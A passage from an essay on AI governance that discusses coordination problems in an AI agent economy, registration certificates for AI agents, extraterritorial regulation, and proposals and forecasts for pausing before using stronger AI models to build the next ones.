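Tomašev and colleagues point out that how closely the agent economy is joined to the human one depends on what all companies and countries do, so no single one can decide it. Each may gain by ignoring limits that the others accept. An exchange that switched to batch auctions could lose customers to one that still executed trades instantly. Exchanges also profit from traders' race for speed because they sell fast connections.

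Within one country, a regulator can impose the same rule on everyone. Tomašev and colleagues discuss making it illegal to deal with unregistered AI agents. Each registered agent would carry a signed digital certificate that other agents could check before a deal. The regulator could cancel the certificate if the agent broke the rules. Nobody would have to inspect every deal, but agents willing to break the law could still trade with one another.

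A country can also apply its rules to foreign companies that sell to its residents, as it does with imported cars. A foreign AI company that makes $5 million a year from German customers will probably follow Germany's approval rules if doing so costs it $1 million. If its trade with other AIs grows until the delays from those rules cost it $20 million, it will be better off leaving Germany. Governments have this influence only while human customers make up a large part of the market, so rules that keep people connected are easier to impose before AIs start trading mostly with one another.

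The proposal to slow AI that has drawn the most attention lately concerns development rather than trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested in November that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. AIs already in use could keep trading at full speed during the wait, which would affect trade only by delaying faster and more capable models.

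Making researchers wait before they use each new AI model might not delay superintelligence by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait, which is what Anthropic has promised. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that promise hopelessly inadequate.

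Competition between countries limits how long any one of them can wait. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so the two would probably have to agree to slow down. A treaty requiring human approval of AI trade would face the same rivalry and might be harder to check. Inspectors could watch a few very large data centres for signs of a forbidden training run, but a government could quietly stop enforcing approval rules across millions of ordinary deals.
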